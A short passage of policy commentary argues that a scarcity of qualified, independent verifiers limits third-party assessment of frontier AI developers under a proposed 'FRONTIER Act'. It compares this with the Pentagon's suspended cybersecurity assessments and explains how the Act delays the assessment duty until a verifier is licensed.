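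The shortage of qualified verifiers will probably limit all of these plans. The Pentagon suspended its outside cybersecurity assessments partly because there were too few assessors. Frontier AI verifiers would have far fewer companies to check, perhaps ten at the top of the FRONTIER Act's scale, but each check needs rarer skills. METR assigned six people to Anthropic alone. Ten teams of that size would need 60 people who understand frontier models, have no financial ties to their developers, and are willing to earn much less than they could building models.

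The FRONTIER Act handles the shortage of verifiers better than the Pentagon did, because it doesn't set a fixed date for the first assessments. The duty to be assessed begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with room for a client, so it never begins if no applicant qualifies.
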